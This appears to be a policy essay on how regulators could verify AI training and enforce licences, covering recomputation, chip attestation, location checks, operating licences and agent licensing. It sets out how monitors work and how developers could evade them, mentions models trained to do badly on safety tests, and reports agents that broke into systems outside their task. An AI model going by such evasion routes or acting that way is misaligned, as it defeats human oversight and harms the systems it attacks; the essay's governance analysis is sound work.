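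The experiments were also tiny by today's standards. Training the GPT-2 model took about 6.5 × 10^18 operations, roughly 15 million times fewer than 10^26. Encouragingly, the memory effect grew stronger in larger models, but it weakened towards the end of training. The method for fixing the order of the data doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of that data during the run. A developer could record the model's attempts for the monitor to check afterwards, but couldn't commit to them beforehand.

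### When honest results disagree

Two chips can do the same calculation correctly and get different answers. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example that amounts to the sum

65,504 + 0.001 − 65,504 + 0.001.

Different chips can give different results for the same calculation. In one case where the exact answer is 0.002, Nvidia's A100 chip gives 0.0020, but its L40S gives 0. Chips store only a limited number of digits, so a tiny number can be lost when added to a huge one, and different chips add and round in different ways. Even on one chip, the order of addition can depend on how many requests a server is handling, according to *DiFR* (2025), a method for checking the answers of finished models. In training, these differences affect every later step, so two honest versions of the same run gradually diverge.

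A monitor therefore needs a limit on how far the recomputed parameters may differ from the reported ones. It can repeat some honest stretches of training on several machines and set the limit a little above the largest difference it finds. The limit must also be far below the distance between two unrelated runs. Choi and colleagues divide the gap between the recomputed and reported parameters by the distance the parameters moved during the stretch. If they moved 100 units and the two results are half a unit apart, the error is 0.5%. If honest repeats never differed by more than 0.8%, the monitor might set its limit at 1%.

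Small error rates add up when the monitor checks many stretches. If an honest stretch fails 1% of the time, an honest developer has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a check of 100 stretches. Reducing that chance to 5% would require an honest stretch to fail less than once in about 2,000 attempts. The monitor could loosen its limit, but that would make forgery easier. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) found that errors grow with the length of the stretch, so shorter stretches would also help. The developer would then have to calculate hashes more often, which slows training.

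The developer probably understands its own numerical errors better than the monitor does, and can use that to keep a deliberate change just within the limit below which the monitor ignores differences. Badash and colleagues point out that nobody has shown that ignoring "small enough" differences is safe when someone is trying to cheat.

Recent research has made the most progress on this problem. According to *DiFR*, two machines can produce identical answers if they use the same type of chip and the same software, and the software always adds numbers in the same order. Badash and colleagues reproduced the results of Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. They fed the chips chosen numbers to discover how they add and round, then wrote a program that does the same. In tests on three families of Nvidia chips, the program exactly reproduced every multiplication of two tables of 4,096 by 4,096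 numbers. With this method, the monitor only has to know which type of chip the developer used, and the developer doesn't have to slow down its training.

However, an ordinary processor is far too slow to repeat whole stretches. At 10^12 operations a second, it would take about 300 years to repeat a stretch of 10^22 operations, but only a fraction of a second to repeat a single multiplication from it. The method is therefore better suited to settling disputes about individual calculations. It also doesn't determine the order in which thousands of chips combine their results, so the developer would have to fix that order in its software.

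If monitors can make exact matching work for whole training runs, forgers will have no error tolerance to exploit. Checking whether two numbers are identical takes no skill, so exact matching would help a monitor that is less capable than the developer more than any refinement of the tolerance could.

Other researchers accept the differences and look for better ways to judge them. *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients, the corrections that training calculates at each step, with a limit based on experiments. *SciCheck* (2026) combines spot-checks of short stretches of training with a statistical judgement of whether the whole run looks genuine. These methods might suit developers whose chips can't reproduce results exactly, but a skilled developer could study them and look for false results that would pass.

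### Chips that report their own work

The monitor may not have to repeat the work if the chip can produce a record of what it did. A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a processor that runs a program out of reach of the machine's owner. It produces a signed statement, called an attestation, of which program it ran and its starting state. The monitor checks the signature and compares the program with the one the developer declared.

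Baker and colleagues think that features built into chips could eventually give the smallest margins of error of any technical method. But a chip's signature only establishes which program ran. Somebody still has to work out what the program does, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem when the developer has deliberately written confusing code. The developer also owns the building and can work on the chips undisturbed. Shavit reports that hardware security specialists generally believe an attacker with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's attestation. He would therefore have inspectors examine chips for damage afterwards, instead of relying on remote reports alone.

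Scale is another obstacle. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the trusted environments on current AI chips are limited to work on a single chip, far too little for a large training run, though Nvidia has indicated that a later generation will support more.

The startup Lucid Computing is developing software for these environments. According to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification*, the software checks whether a chip is running a particular model or being used for training, and gives outsiders only a yes or no. Another company, Amodo Design, repeats parts of an AI workload and compares the outputs, so an auditor can confirm that a data centre is running an approved model and not training a new one. The article gives no error rates or slowdown figures for either system. It notes that neither can detect training in hidden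 data centres and that both depend on the cooperation of the company under inspection.

### Recording what leaves the building

A monitor could record everything that enters or leaves the data centre, without looking inside the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes devices on the cables that hash the traffic and send only the hashes to the monitor, while the developer keeps the messages. Later, the monitor picks hashes at random, and the developer has to produce the matching messages and show that its declared work generated them. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

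The design is unusual because neither side has to trust the other's electronics. An optical splitter with no processor divides the light in the cable that carries the hashes, so the developer can see exactly what the monitor receives and confirm that it contains only hashes, but cannot alter it. The device also evens out the timing of messages and replaces some of the numbers in their headers, since a developer could use either to smuggle out information.

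Nobody has built the device yet, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could make a demonstration version in a few months. A developer could still train a model in secret, but the device would make it hard to send that model out through the cables. If the developer kept the model inside and let customers use it, its answers would not match those of the declared model. Guards would have to make sure that nobody carried the model out, since even a large one fits on a portable drive. The monitor would also need to recompute the declared work, which Cankaya and colleagues leave to others.

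A monitor would learn more from the devices that Baker and colleagues suggest placing between chips, because these could show the training itself. But the strongest versions would require new hardware next to the chips.

### A data centre that both sides trust

Developers won't want to send their models and data to a government office for recomputation. Shavit proposes a small "trusted cluster" with no connection to the outside world. The developer would bring the transcript, and the cluster would confirm that it matched the hashes handed over earlier. The two sides would then run the tests there, and only the results would leave. For the 1% check in the table, a cluster of 1,000 chips would need about a month per run. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost $30 million.

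*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computers "a tall order" for rival states. A government that licenses its own companies has an easier task, because it can choose the site and guard it. The developer would still worry about leaks, and the monitor would need to be sure that nobody from the company had tampered with the machines.

The cluster also needs chips that can reproduce the developer's results, which may be impossible to buy if the company designs its own. Choi and colleagues suggest having the developer repeat a chosen stretch of training on its own machines and save more checkpoints. The monitor would then pick a smaller piece, and the process would repeat until the piece was small enough for the monitor to check. If the developer split a stretch of 10^22 operations into 100 pieces, each would take only about 70 chip-hours.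 But if one of those pieces was false, a monitor that checked one at random would have a 1% chance of finding it.

The developer's own software has to run in the cluster, and it might behave differently there, as Volkswagen's did in laboratory emissions tests. Baker and colleagues list code and data designed to fool partial recomputation as a problem that needs more research. Requiring the developer to hand over hashes of its code before training would stop it from writing a special version for the test. But the original code could still contain a trick, and finding it would take skilled programmers.

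### Assurance and secrecy

An inspection thorough enough to confirm that a developer is complying may also reveal things the developer has good reason to hide. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is why arms control is so rare. States need to inspect each other's facilities to know whether a rival is keeping its promises, but what they learn could help them in a later war. An article in War on the Rocks applies the argument to AI data centres, where a monitor checking one training run might also learn how a company organises its research or which sites do military work.

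The same problem arises between a government and its own companies. Companies can't opt out of the law, but they can fight it in court and hand over as little as possible. A leak could also harm the monitor's own country by giving a company's methods to its rivals or to a foreign government.

A War on the Rocks article proposes "filterable" monitoring, because a monitor's promise to ignore secrets isn't enough. The system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the company verify what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. The article concedes that it is still conjecture whether this can work for AI computing against a hostile state.

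Some of the designs already do much to protect developers' secrets. Cankaya and colleagues' optical splitter lets the developer see everything the monitor receives. A trusted cluster that outputs only "match" or "no match" reveals at most one bit per check. A thousand checks would reveal at most a thousand bits, far too few to steal a one-terabyte model, which contains about eight trillion.

Records about the work can still reveal a lot. War on the Rocks warns that a series of summary reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that breakdowns could show how reliable its computers are. A rival could combine this with satellite images and job advertisements to work out when to expect the next model. The monitor could also store the records and analyse them years later with better AI. Better AI therefore helps the monitor detect cheating, but it also gives companies more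 reason to resist monitoring.

Filtering is also possible only for some licence conditions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes secure processors that would gather detailed records from many chips and release only a general conclusion. The processors could confirm a claim that a computer can check automatically, such as "the run used fewer than 10^26 operations", but not one that needs judgement, such as "this was safety research". For claims that need judgement, the paper suggests that an AI agent might one day examine everything on the monitor's behalf and report only its conclusion. But the monitor would then depend on an AI system that the developer might know how to deceive.

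### What each method takes on trust

| Method | What the monitor can learn | What it takes on trust | How much a developer's skill helps it cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation with exact matching | Whether sampled work gives the recorded result | The record is complete and the cluster's chips are sound | Little |
| Recomputation with a tolerance | Whether the result is close enough | Nobody has hidden a harmful change within the tolerance | A lot |
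| Memorisation tests | Whether the model saw the declared data | The developer added nothing else | A lot |
| Trusted execution environments | Which program ran | The chip's maker, its secret keys and its resistance to tampering | A lot, if the developer can get at the chips |
| Network records | Whether outgoing data matches the declared work | Nothing leaves by another way, and somebody can recompute the work | Some |

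Recomputation with exact matching looks the most promising against a developer as capable as the monitor, because a correct multiplication has the same answer whoever checks it. Nobody has yet shown that it works for a run on thousands of chips. It also can't detect work missing from the transcript, so the monitor would still need Shavit's snapshots or compute accounting for that.

Even a true transcript may be hard to interpret. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 80,000 years to get through 15 trillion tokens of training data. The monitor would have to search the data with AI, and a skilled developer might disguise forbidden material so that the search missed it. The number of operations is much easier to read from a transcript. A licence condition that limits this number therefore suits a weaker monitor better than one that bans certain kinds of data.

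According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, physical inspections can often substitute for the technology until it is ready. Shavit also suggests that companies start publishing hashes of their transcripts now. At 32 bytes each, the hashes of 10,000 checkpoints would total only about 320 kilobytes. If licences required developers to publish the hashes and keep the transcripts, a monitor with better tools could check today's runs in a few years. It might be too late by then to contain an illegal model, but the company would still have reason to fear a penalty.

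## What can the chips themselves enforce?

Recomputation and compute accounting can reveal a breach, but somebody then has to stop it. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into a chip or its housing that reports on or limits what the chip does. Some could stop a breach that the monitor has not noticed.

Researchers and legislators have concentrated on four designs. Location verification estimates where a chip is. A chip operating licence stops a chip from working unless the monitor keeps renewing its permission. A fixed set limits which other chips a chip can exchange data with at high speed. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee puts a small programmable processor beside the chip to check the chip's work against rules. Only location verification is coming into commercial use, and it can't stop anything by itself.

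A licensed developer keeps its chips in its own buildings for years, and its engineers may understand them better than the monitor does. A mechanism that works against a smuggler may therefore fail against a leading AI company.

### Timing a chip's reply

A location check has four steps:

1. The factory gives each chip a secret number and records the matching public number.
2. A computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number.
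3. The chip signs the random number and sends it back. The owner can't prepare this reply in advance.
4. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond. Because the signal has to go there and back,

greatest possible distance in kilometres = 100 × round trip in milliseconds.

If the signal travels through fibre, a reply that takes 10 milliseconds must come from within about 1,000 km. The owner can make the chip seem further away by adding a delay, but can't remove the time the signal needs to travel. Radio signals travel about 50% faster through air than light does through fibre, so a cautious monitor would allow for 1,500 km.

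Suppose an American company sells chips to a data centre in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km away, so a chip there would need at least 20 milliseconds to reply to a landmark server in Singapore over fibre. If the reply takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is not in China.

Real cables take detours and network equipment adds delays, so the estimate is rough. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. A monitor could distinguish Singapore from China, but not two buildings in the same city. A developer that moved chips from a declared data centre to a warehouse across town would probably pass the check.

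An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a method that might suit domestic licensing better, in which machines in the same place regularly confirm that their neighbours are still nearby. The monitor doesn't learn exactly where the machines are, but an owner couldn't secretly move one without moving the whole group.

A missing reply is hard to interpret, because the chip may be broken, switched off or in a secret data centre. If 1% of 100,000 chips failed to answer in a month, inspectors would have 1,000 chips to trace. For this reason, CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) recommends combining timed replies with physical inspections. It compared methods by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they were, and found this combination more robust than video inspections, inventory software or asking owners to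 mail in chips.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimates in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that a software-only scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. The two assessments may differ partly because inspectors who follow up missing replies cost much more than the software. CSET expects the system to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, a more modest aim than locating every chip.

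### Licences that expire

In *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, proposed chip operating licences and fixed sets as features that might let companies export advanced chips under lighter controls. An operating licence could work as follows:

1. The maker stores the monitor's public number in the chip, so that the chip can check the monitor's signature.
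2. The owner sends the monitor the chip's identity and a random number that the chip has just produced.
3. The monitor looks up the chip in its register. If the owner is entitled to use it, the monitor signs a message that allows this chip to do a fixed amount of work.
4. The chip checks the message and starts counting. When it has used up its allowance, it stops or slows down until a new message arrives.

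The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old message. The chip counts work rather than days, so it doesn't need a clock that the owner could stop. It doesn't need an internet connection either, since someone could bring the message on a memory stick.

A hidden chip that needs an operating licence eventually stops working even if the monitor never finds it, whereas one that only ignores a location check keeps working while inspectors look for it. Operating licences therefore give a large advantage to a monitor that is no better at searching than the developer is at hiding.

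The monitor must decide how much work each message should allow. A long allowance lets a company continue for some time after the monitor stops renewing, while a short one makes honest data centres depend on the monitor's computers. The figures in the table are based on chips that work constantly and renew on different dates.

| Length of allowance | Most of a 100-day run that a company could still finish | Chips that would stop if the licensing system failed for a week |
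|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 90% | 8% |
| 30 days | 30% | 23% |
| 7 days | 7% | 100% |
| 1 day | 1% | 100% |

An allowance of about 30 days would stop most of a large run without turning a brief technical failure into a national emergency. But it would do little against a company that had nearly finished its run.

An operating licence also doesn't show what a chip is doing. A company with permission to run 100,000 chips for its customers could train a forbidden model on some of them. The monitor could grant only the chip-hours needed for the company's declared jobs, but the company could then exaggerate how many those jobs need, as it could in compute accounting.

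Chips already sold are another gap. A maker might be able to add the licence check to some of them by updating their firmware, the software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions. But an owner who wanted to avoid the check would keep the old firmware.

### Limiting which chips can work together

In a fixed set, each chip has a list of partners. When another chip connects, the two exchange signed messages to establish their identities. They can exchange data at full speed if the other chip is on the list, but only slowly if it isn't.

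This would make it hard to build a large training cluster out of many small purchases, while letting buyers use finished models. A set of 256 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would take about three years to complete a training run of 10^25 operations and about 31 years to complete one of 10^26.

The slow connection matters because chips in ordinary training share corrections after every step. For a model with 400 billion parameters, the corrections might come to 800 gigabytes. A link of 400 gigabits a second could carry them in 16 seconds, but a link of one gigabit a second would take 1.8 hours. Over a run of 10,000 steps, two sets of chips joined by the slow link would spend about two years exchanging corrections.

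Newer training methods weaken this limit. If the two sets shared their results only every 500 steps, the transfers would take about 36 hours in total over the same link. A developer could therefore spread a run over many sets by using the methods from Prime Intellect's experiments at a much larger scale, though possibly with some loss of efficiency. Lowering the permitted speed further would help, but would also interfere with ordinary uses that move a lot of data.

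Fixed sets would also do little to control a licensed developer, which needs thousands of chips that can work together. Their main use would be to let universities and small firms buy chips without a licence, so that the monitor could concentrate on the few companies with unrestricted chips. When a chip was replaced during repairs, somebody would have to authorise the new one to join the set.

### A rule-checker in a sealed case

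In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, James Petrie and colleagues propose the most ambitious design. They would put the AI chip, its memory and a second processor into a sealed case. All data entering or leaving the chip would pass through the second processor, which they call the guarantee processor.

Suppose the law requires a licence for any training run that uses more than 10^26 operations. Each guarantee processor counts the operations its own chip performs for a run. The processors exchange signed totals, and as the sum approaches 10^26, they block the chips from continuing the run without a signed licence.

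The same hardware could enforce other rules. It could run a standard test on a model at intervals and stop training if the score passed a limit. It could also encrypt a finished model so that only approved devices could run it, which would help against theft as well as unlicensed deployment. But Petrie and colleagues accept that a developer might train a model to do badly on the tests, and that making tests resistant to this is a very difficult unsolved problem.

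The rules have to change as training methods do, so the guarantee processor would need regular firmware updates, for example every three months. If the owner didn't install an update, the chip would stop working. Depending on the arrangement, the chip's owner, a regulator or several governments acting together could write the rules.

If someone tried to open the case, sensors would trigger a circuit that erased the secret numbers inside, so the chip could no longer sign valid reports. The circuit could also destroy the chip by blowing many microscopic fuses.

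Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the design can work, but expect early versions to have weaker security and simpler rules. Other experts are much less sure. Estimates in the United Nations brief on verification range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Those estimates are for hardware that rival states could trust, and a government regulating its own companies might accept something weaker.

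Retrofitting is a partial substitute. The United Nations brief mentions tamper-detecting power meters and network monitors that an owner could install around existing chips. These devices can measure energy use and traffic but not what a chip is calculating.

| Mechanism | What it can prove | What it can stop | Works on chips already sold | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Something with the chip's secret number is within a certain distance | Nothing by itself | Yes, if they can sign replies | Under $1 million for software, according to IAPS, plus inspections | Coming into use |
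| Chip operating licence | The chip had permission to run | Work beyond the allowance | Mostly no | Cheap messages, but costly design and security | Proposal |
| Fixed set | The chip couldn't join a larger high-speed cluster | Ordinary large training runs | Mostly no | New networking controls and harder repairs | Proposal |
| Flexible guarantee | Any claim the second processor can calculate | Work that breaks a rule it can check | No | Tens of millions of dollars in the most optimistic estimates | Research |

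### When the developer owns the chips

All four mechanisms depend on secret numbers and on hardware or firmware that the owner must not be able to change. But the owner can study its chips for as long as it likes and ruin many of them while practising attacks, so it could probably defeat a chip's attestation, as Shavit warned.

How much that matters depends on whether the attacker has to repeat the work for every chip. Suppose opening a case without triggering the sensors takes ten hours of skilled work. A run of 10^26 operations in 100 days needs about 29,000 chips, so preparing them would take one engineer about 150 years, or a team of 150 about a year. A team that large would find it hard to keep the work secret.

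After four years of efficiency gains, the same capability might need only about 360 chips, which one engineer could open in about two years. Robots or better tools could shorten the work, and a developer with advanced AI systems might find such tools sooner than the monitor expects.

A flaw in the firmware is more dangerous because the developer may be able to use it on every chip at once. A skilled developer might find it first and say nothing. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source so that outside experts can look for flaws too. Regular updates would let the monitor fix the ones they found. But the developer needs only one that everyone else has missed, and AI systems that are good at finding software flaws help the developer as much as they help the monitor.

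If a developer extracts the secret key from one chip, another device can answer location checks in that chip's place. The damage stays small if every chip has its own key and the monitor can cancel it. But anyone who steals the key the monitor uses to sign operating licences can authorise any chip.

The monitor could divide its signing power among five institutions and require three of them to approve each licence. If each institution had a 5% chance of having its share stolen in a given year, independently of the others, thieves would have about a 0.1% chance of obtaining at least three shares that year. The thefts might not be independent, because a flaw in software that all five used would expose them together.

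Some developers also design their own chips, as Google has for years. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites two sources who say that Google's parent company, Alphabet, already tracks the location of its chips to protect them against theft, which suggests that the technology works at scale. But if the monitor relied on such a system, the company under inspection would have written the firmware, chosen the secret numbers and run the servers that collected the replies.

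A licensing law could require an independent company to design the guarantee processor and supervise its installation at the factory. Since TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, including those that AI companies design, a government with influence over TSMC could insist that it include an approved mechanism in all of them. Inspectors could then pick finished chips at random and compare them with the approved design.

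This comparison would take considerable skill, because a chip contains billions of tiny components and a small deliberate change could be hard to recognise. But if the developer had changed all its chips in the same way, inspectors could concentrate on a few of them. The monitor could also ask rival chip companies for help, since they would have the expertise and a motive to expose cheating.

### Seals and inspections

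A tamper-evident case only has to show damage that an inspector can recognise afterwards, whereas a tamper-proof one has to defeat every attack invented during the chip's lifetime. The law could make a broken seal an offence unless the developer had reported it, so the monitor wouldn't have to know how the developer opened the case or what it did to the chip. The IAEA uses seals on nuclear equipment and containers for much the same purpose.

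Suppose a company with 100,000 chips alters 29,000 of them for a secret run. If inspectors can recognise every altered chip, they have a 97% chance of finding at least one by examining ten chips at random. If they can recognise only half of the altered chips, they need to examine about 20 for a similar chance. Inspectors therefore need to examine very few chips, as long as a dangerous run needs a large part of the company's stock.

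Inspectors need to examine more chips as training becomes more efficient, because the company can alter fewer of them. With 3,200 altered chips, inspectors would need to examine about 94 for a 95% chance of finding one. With 360, they would need to examine about 830, and innocent damage would also become a problem. If repairs and accidents broke 0.5% of the seals each year, the company would have 500 broken seals to explain and could hide 360 altered chips among them. The monitor would have to demand every damaged chip and examine it closely.

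Inspection also finds the damage only after it has happened, when the company may already have finished its model. A licensed domestic company may still be deterred, since a court can fine it and punish its staff. Petrie and colleagues argue for automatic enforcement partly because deterrence fails against terrorists who don't fear punishment and states strong enough to resist it. A seal would be little use against either group, and only a chip that stopped working would help.

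### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tracking software

The Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill that members of Congress introduced in May 2025, has advanced further than any other legislation on these mechanisms. By 4 December 2026, the leaders of the House and Senate and the relevant committee chairs had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. They had not released the final text, and the defence bill still had to pass. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so the Act is likely to become law. As of November, the Trump administration had discussed the measures with legislators but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

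The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee approved in March would require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that go to or move within foreign countries, so it wouldn't cover an American developer training a model in the United States. The Commerce Department could choose either a technical mechanism, such as timed replies, or periodic inspections of the buyer's site. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the inspections need not be random or unannounced, which would give a dishonest buyer time to prepare.

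The department would have one year to introduce the requirement. It would also have to set rules for reporting chips whose location the mechanism failed to confirm, including any signs of tampering. The department would have two years to study stronger mechanisms and another two to introduce them if it chose to require them, so they might not become compulsory until the end of 2030. The deadlines were shorter in the 2025 version. Rehman, who has no legal training, blames industry pressure for the change but offers no direct evidence.

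The March text would also allow, but not require, the department to keep a record of where every exported advanced chip is and who uses it. This may be the bill's most useful provision for AI licensing, because compute accounting needs such a register. Another law would have to add chips that stayed in the United States.

Nvidia has begun to track some chips before the law requires it to. On 30 November, it announced that some foreign cloud companies specialising in AI would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for confirming which chips they have and where. The Commerce Department could use the information in audits, and Nvidia would also visit customers after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

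The owner installs a program on its servers to collect information about the chips and send it to a service run by Nvidia. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software estimates location partly from communication delays. For the two most recent generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it can also obtain signed evidence that the hardware is genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The software also runs on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but does not offer this feature for those chips.

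Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, while an estimate cited by Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?* is that over 450,000 were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The programme's size is a poor guide to how well it would catch smugglers, since honest customers have the least reason to avoid it. Nvidia gave no starting date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News, and disclosed no penalties for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

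Nvidia also has an interest in the results, because strict checks could reduce its sales. CSET recommends that an independent operator certified by the Commerce Department run the landmarks and reporting servers. One recent case supports this advice. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the sales figure Nvidia gave the US government for one customer, Megaspeed, was about 50,000 chips too low. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, is under criminal investigation over suspected smuggling to China and says it complies with export controls.

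### Representative Foster's plan

The Chip Security Act would help officials find a smuggled chip but not switch it off. Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor who designed chips when he was a physicist, plans a stricter bill for 2027. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), that bill would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip, and the chip would have to verify the licence before connecting.

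Foster has wanted something like this since at least 2025. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* described an earlier plan to stop chips from starting up without a valid export licence. The new proposal has no published text, so it is unclear whether chips would be checked only at start-up or would need an allowance that expires. A chip checked only at start-up could run for months if nobody restarted it, whereas an expiring allowance would force regular renewals. It is also unclear whether the rule would apply to chips inside the United States. If it did, Congress would have created a tool for enforcing AI training licences, even though the bill is meant to stop smuggling.

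### Is tracking feasible?

Industry objections have changed as the technology has become harder to dismiss. In 2025, Nvidia told congressional staff that the tracking the Chip Security Act required was impossible without entirely new technology, and that smugglers could easily fool it anyway, according to former staff cited by Freedom Bunker. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

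Foster says that Nvidia's representatives told him something different in private. He recalls their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this", although they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says developers have already built prototypes for the H100. The industry wants proof that tracking works worldwide before any law requires it, but the group objects that nobody can supply that proof without first using the system worldwide.

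Nvidia's own announcement in November largely confirms that some form of tracking is possible, but not that it can withstand a determined cheat. Nvidia's complaint about deception is more persuasive on this second point. A trial on cooperative customers can measure ordinary failures and delays, but a separate team would have to try to defeat the system to find out how secure it is.

Even secure location tracking would miss some foreign use of chips, because a foreign company can rent a chip through the cloud without the chip leaving its approved building. Joseph Hoefer, in *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, would rather have the government vet customers better, watch resellers more closely and monitor cloud services. These measures can be used alongside tracking, since better vetting reduces the number of dishonest buyers and tracking may help find those who still pass.

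### Shutdown and misuse

The objection to remote shutdown is more serious. In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer wrote that building backdoors and kill switches into chips "would be a gift to hackers". A kill switch lets someone disable a device from a distance. If criminals or a hostile state gained control of one, they could shut down data centres that hospitals, banks and armies depend on.

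China's government has similar fears about American chips. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, contained a backdoor. Nvidia denied that it did. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* argues that timing a chip's reply requires neither a backdoor nor a kill switch, and that the Chip Security Act doesn't require them either. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill prohibited any feature that could disable a chip without due process.

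That answers the objection to location verification, but not to operating licences. A chip with an expiring licence need not accept shutdown commands, but a government can still shut it down by refusing to renew the licence. An attacker could also cause shutdowns by keeping the licensing system offline. Separate backup systems would reduce this risk. Longer allowances would give engineers more time to repair the system, but would also slow the monitor's response to a breach.

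Petrie and colleagues' design partly addresses the problem by separating the tamper sensors from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can destroy a chip remotely. The guarantee processor could still block the chip if its owner missed an update. A government that controlled the updates could use this power against a political opponent, a company that criticised it or an ally in a trade dispute.

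Requiring several institutions or countries to approve each change would make such misuse harder. Petrie and colleagues also include a category of work that chips would always allow, whatever rules came later, so a hospital could be sure its existing medical software would keep running. Both protections also limit the monitor, because several governments may fail to agree on an urgent rule, and a developer might disguise forbidden training as work that the chips must always allow.

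Foreign customers may not find these protections sufficient. Transformer reports that Nvidia sees their lack of trust as a threat to its market share. If buyers turned to Chinese chips without such mechanisms, the United States would lose both the sales and the ability to monitor the chips. That risk is smaller for a law that applies only to American developers, since they can't easily replace Nvidia's chips or their own. It is largest for operating licences on exported chips, because buyers would have to trust a foreign government not to stop their computers.

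## How could a licence for deployed agents be enforced?

Controls built into chips are less useful for policing agents than for policing training. Training a large model takes thousands of chips, but one or two servers can hold the finished model and run many agents at once. The rest of an agent is ordinary software that passes instructions to the model and carries out its replies, and this software can run on any rented computer, even in a different country from the model. A monitor would therefore have to enforce an agent licence mainly where agents act, such as on websites, and through the records of the companies that run the models.

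### What the licence would cover

The licence could apply to the model, to the company operating it or to each running agent.

There are few leading models, so a monitor could examine each one closely. But the same model can be much safer in one product than in another. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI ran preliminary experiments to measure how likely its models were to break into systems outside their task. They could be more than 100 times less likely to do so when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get. A licence for a model would therefore have to specify those safeguards too.

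Licensing the company that operates an agent gives the monitor a company to inspect and fine. British financial regulation already works roughly this way. The Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) reports that whether a firm needs authorisation depends on what its agent does. A firm whose assistant explains household spending might not need authorisation until an update lets the assistant help users apply for credit. An agent licence could similarly require a new assessment when an update lets the agent use new data sources or take new kinds of action, or reduces human oversight.

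The third option is to license each running agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes identifiers for individual instances, such as a single chat session, and compares them with the identifier of a particular Boeing 747. A monitor could use these identifiers to stop one agent without stopping every agent that uses the same model.

However, agents are much harder to count than aircraft or chips. OpenAI's July experiments launched tens of thousands of them, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A company that started 20,000 a day would need more than seven million registrations a year. An operator can also copy an agent in seconds or change its model, memory and tools as it works, whereas a chip keeps its serial number for life. Legislators would have to define when a copied or changed agent counts as a new one.

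Estonia's government has drafted a bill that avoids some of these problems by registering people's use of agents. A person would receive an extra code that distinguishes them from the software acting for them. At first, only private individuals could register, with one agent each, according to ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous*. That might suit someone filing a tax return, but not a company with thousands of agents. For such companies, the most workable scheme is probably to license the operator, whose computers then give each agent an identifier automatically.

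### Signed permission from a person

An identifier is more useful if it leads to someone responsible. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes signed messages in which a user gives an agent permission to carry out certain tasks. A system of this kind could work as follows:

1. A person proves their identity to a service that websites trust.
2. The person signs a message that names the agent and lists what it may do, with any limits and an expiry time.
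3. The agent sends this message with its requests, and the website checks the signature and the limits.
4. When the permission expires, or someone cancels it, the website refuses further requests.

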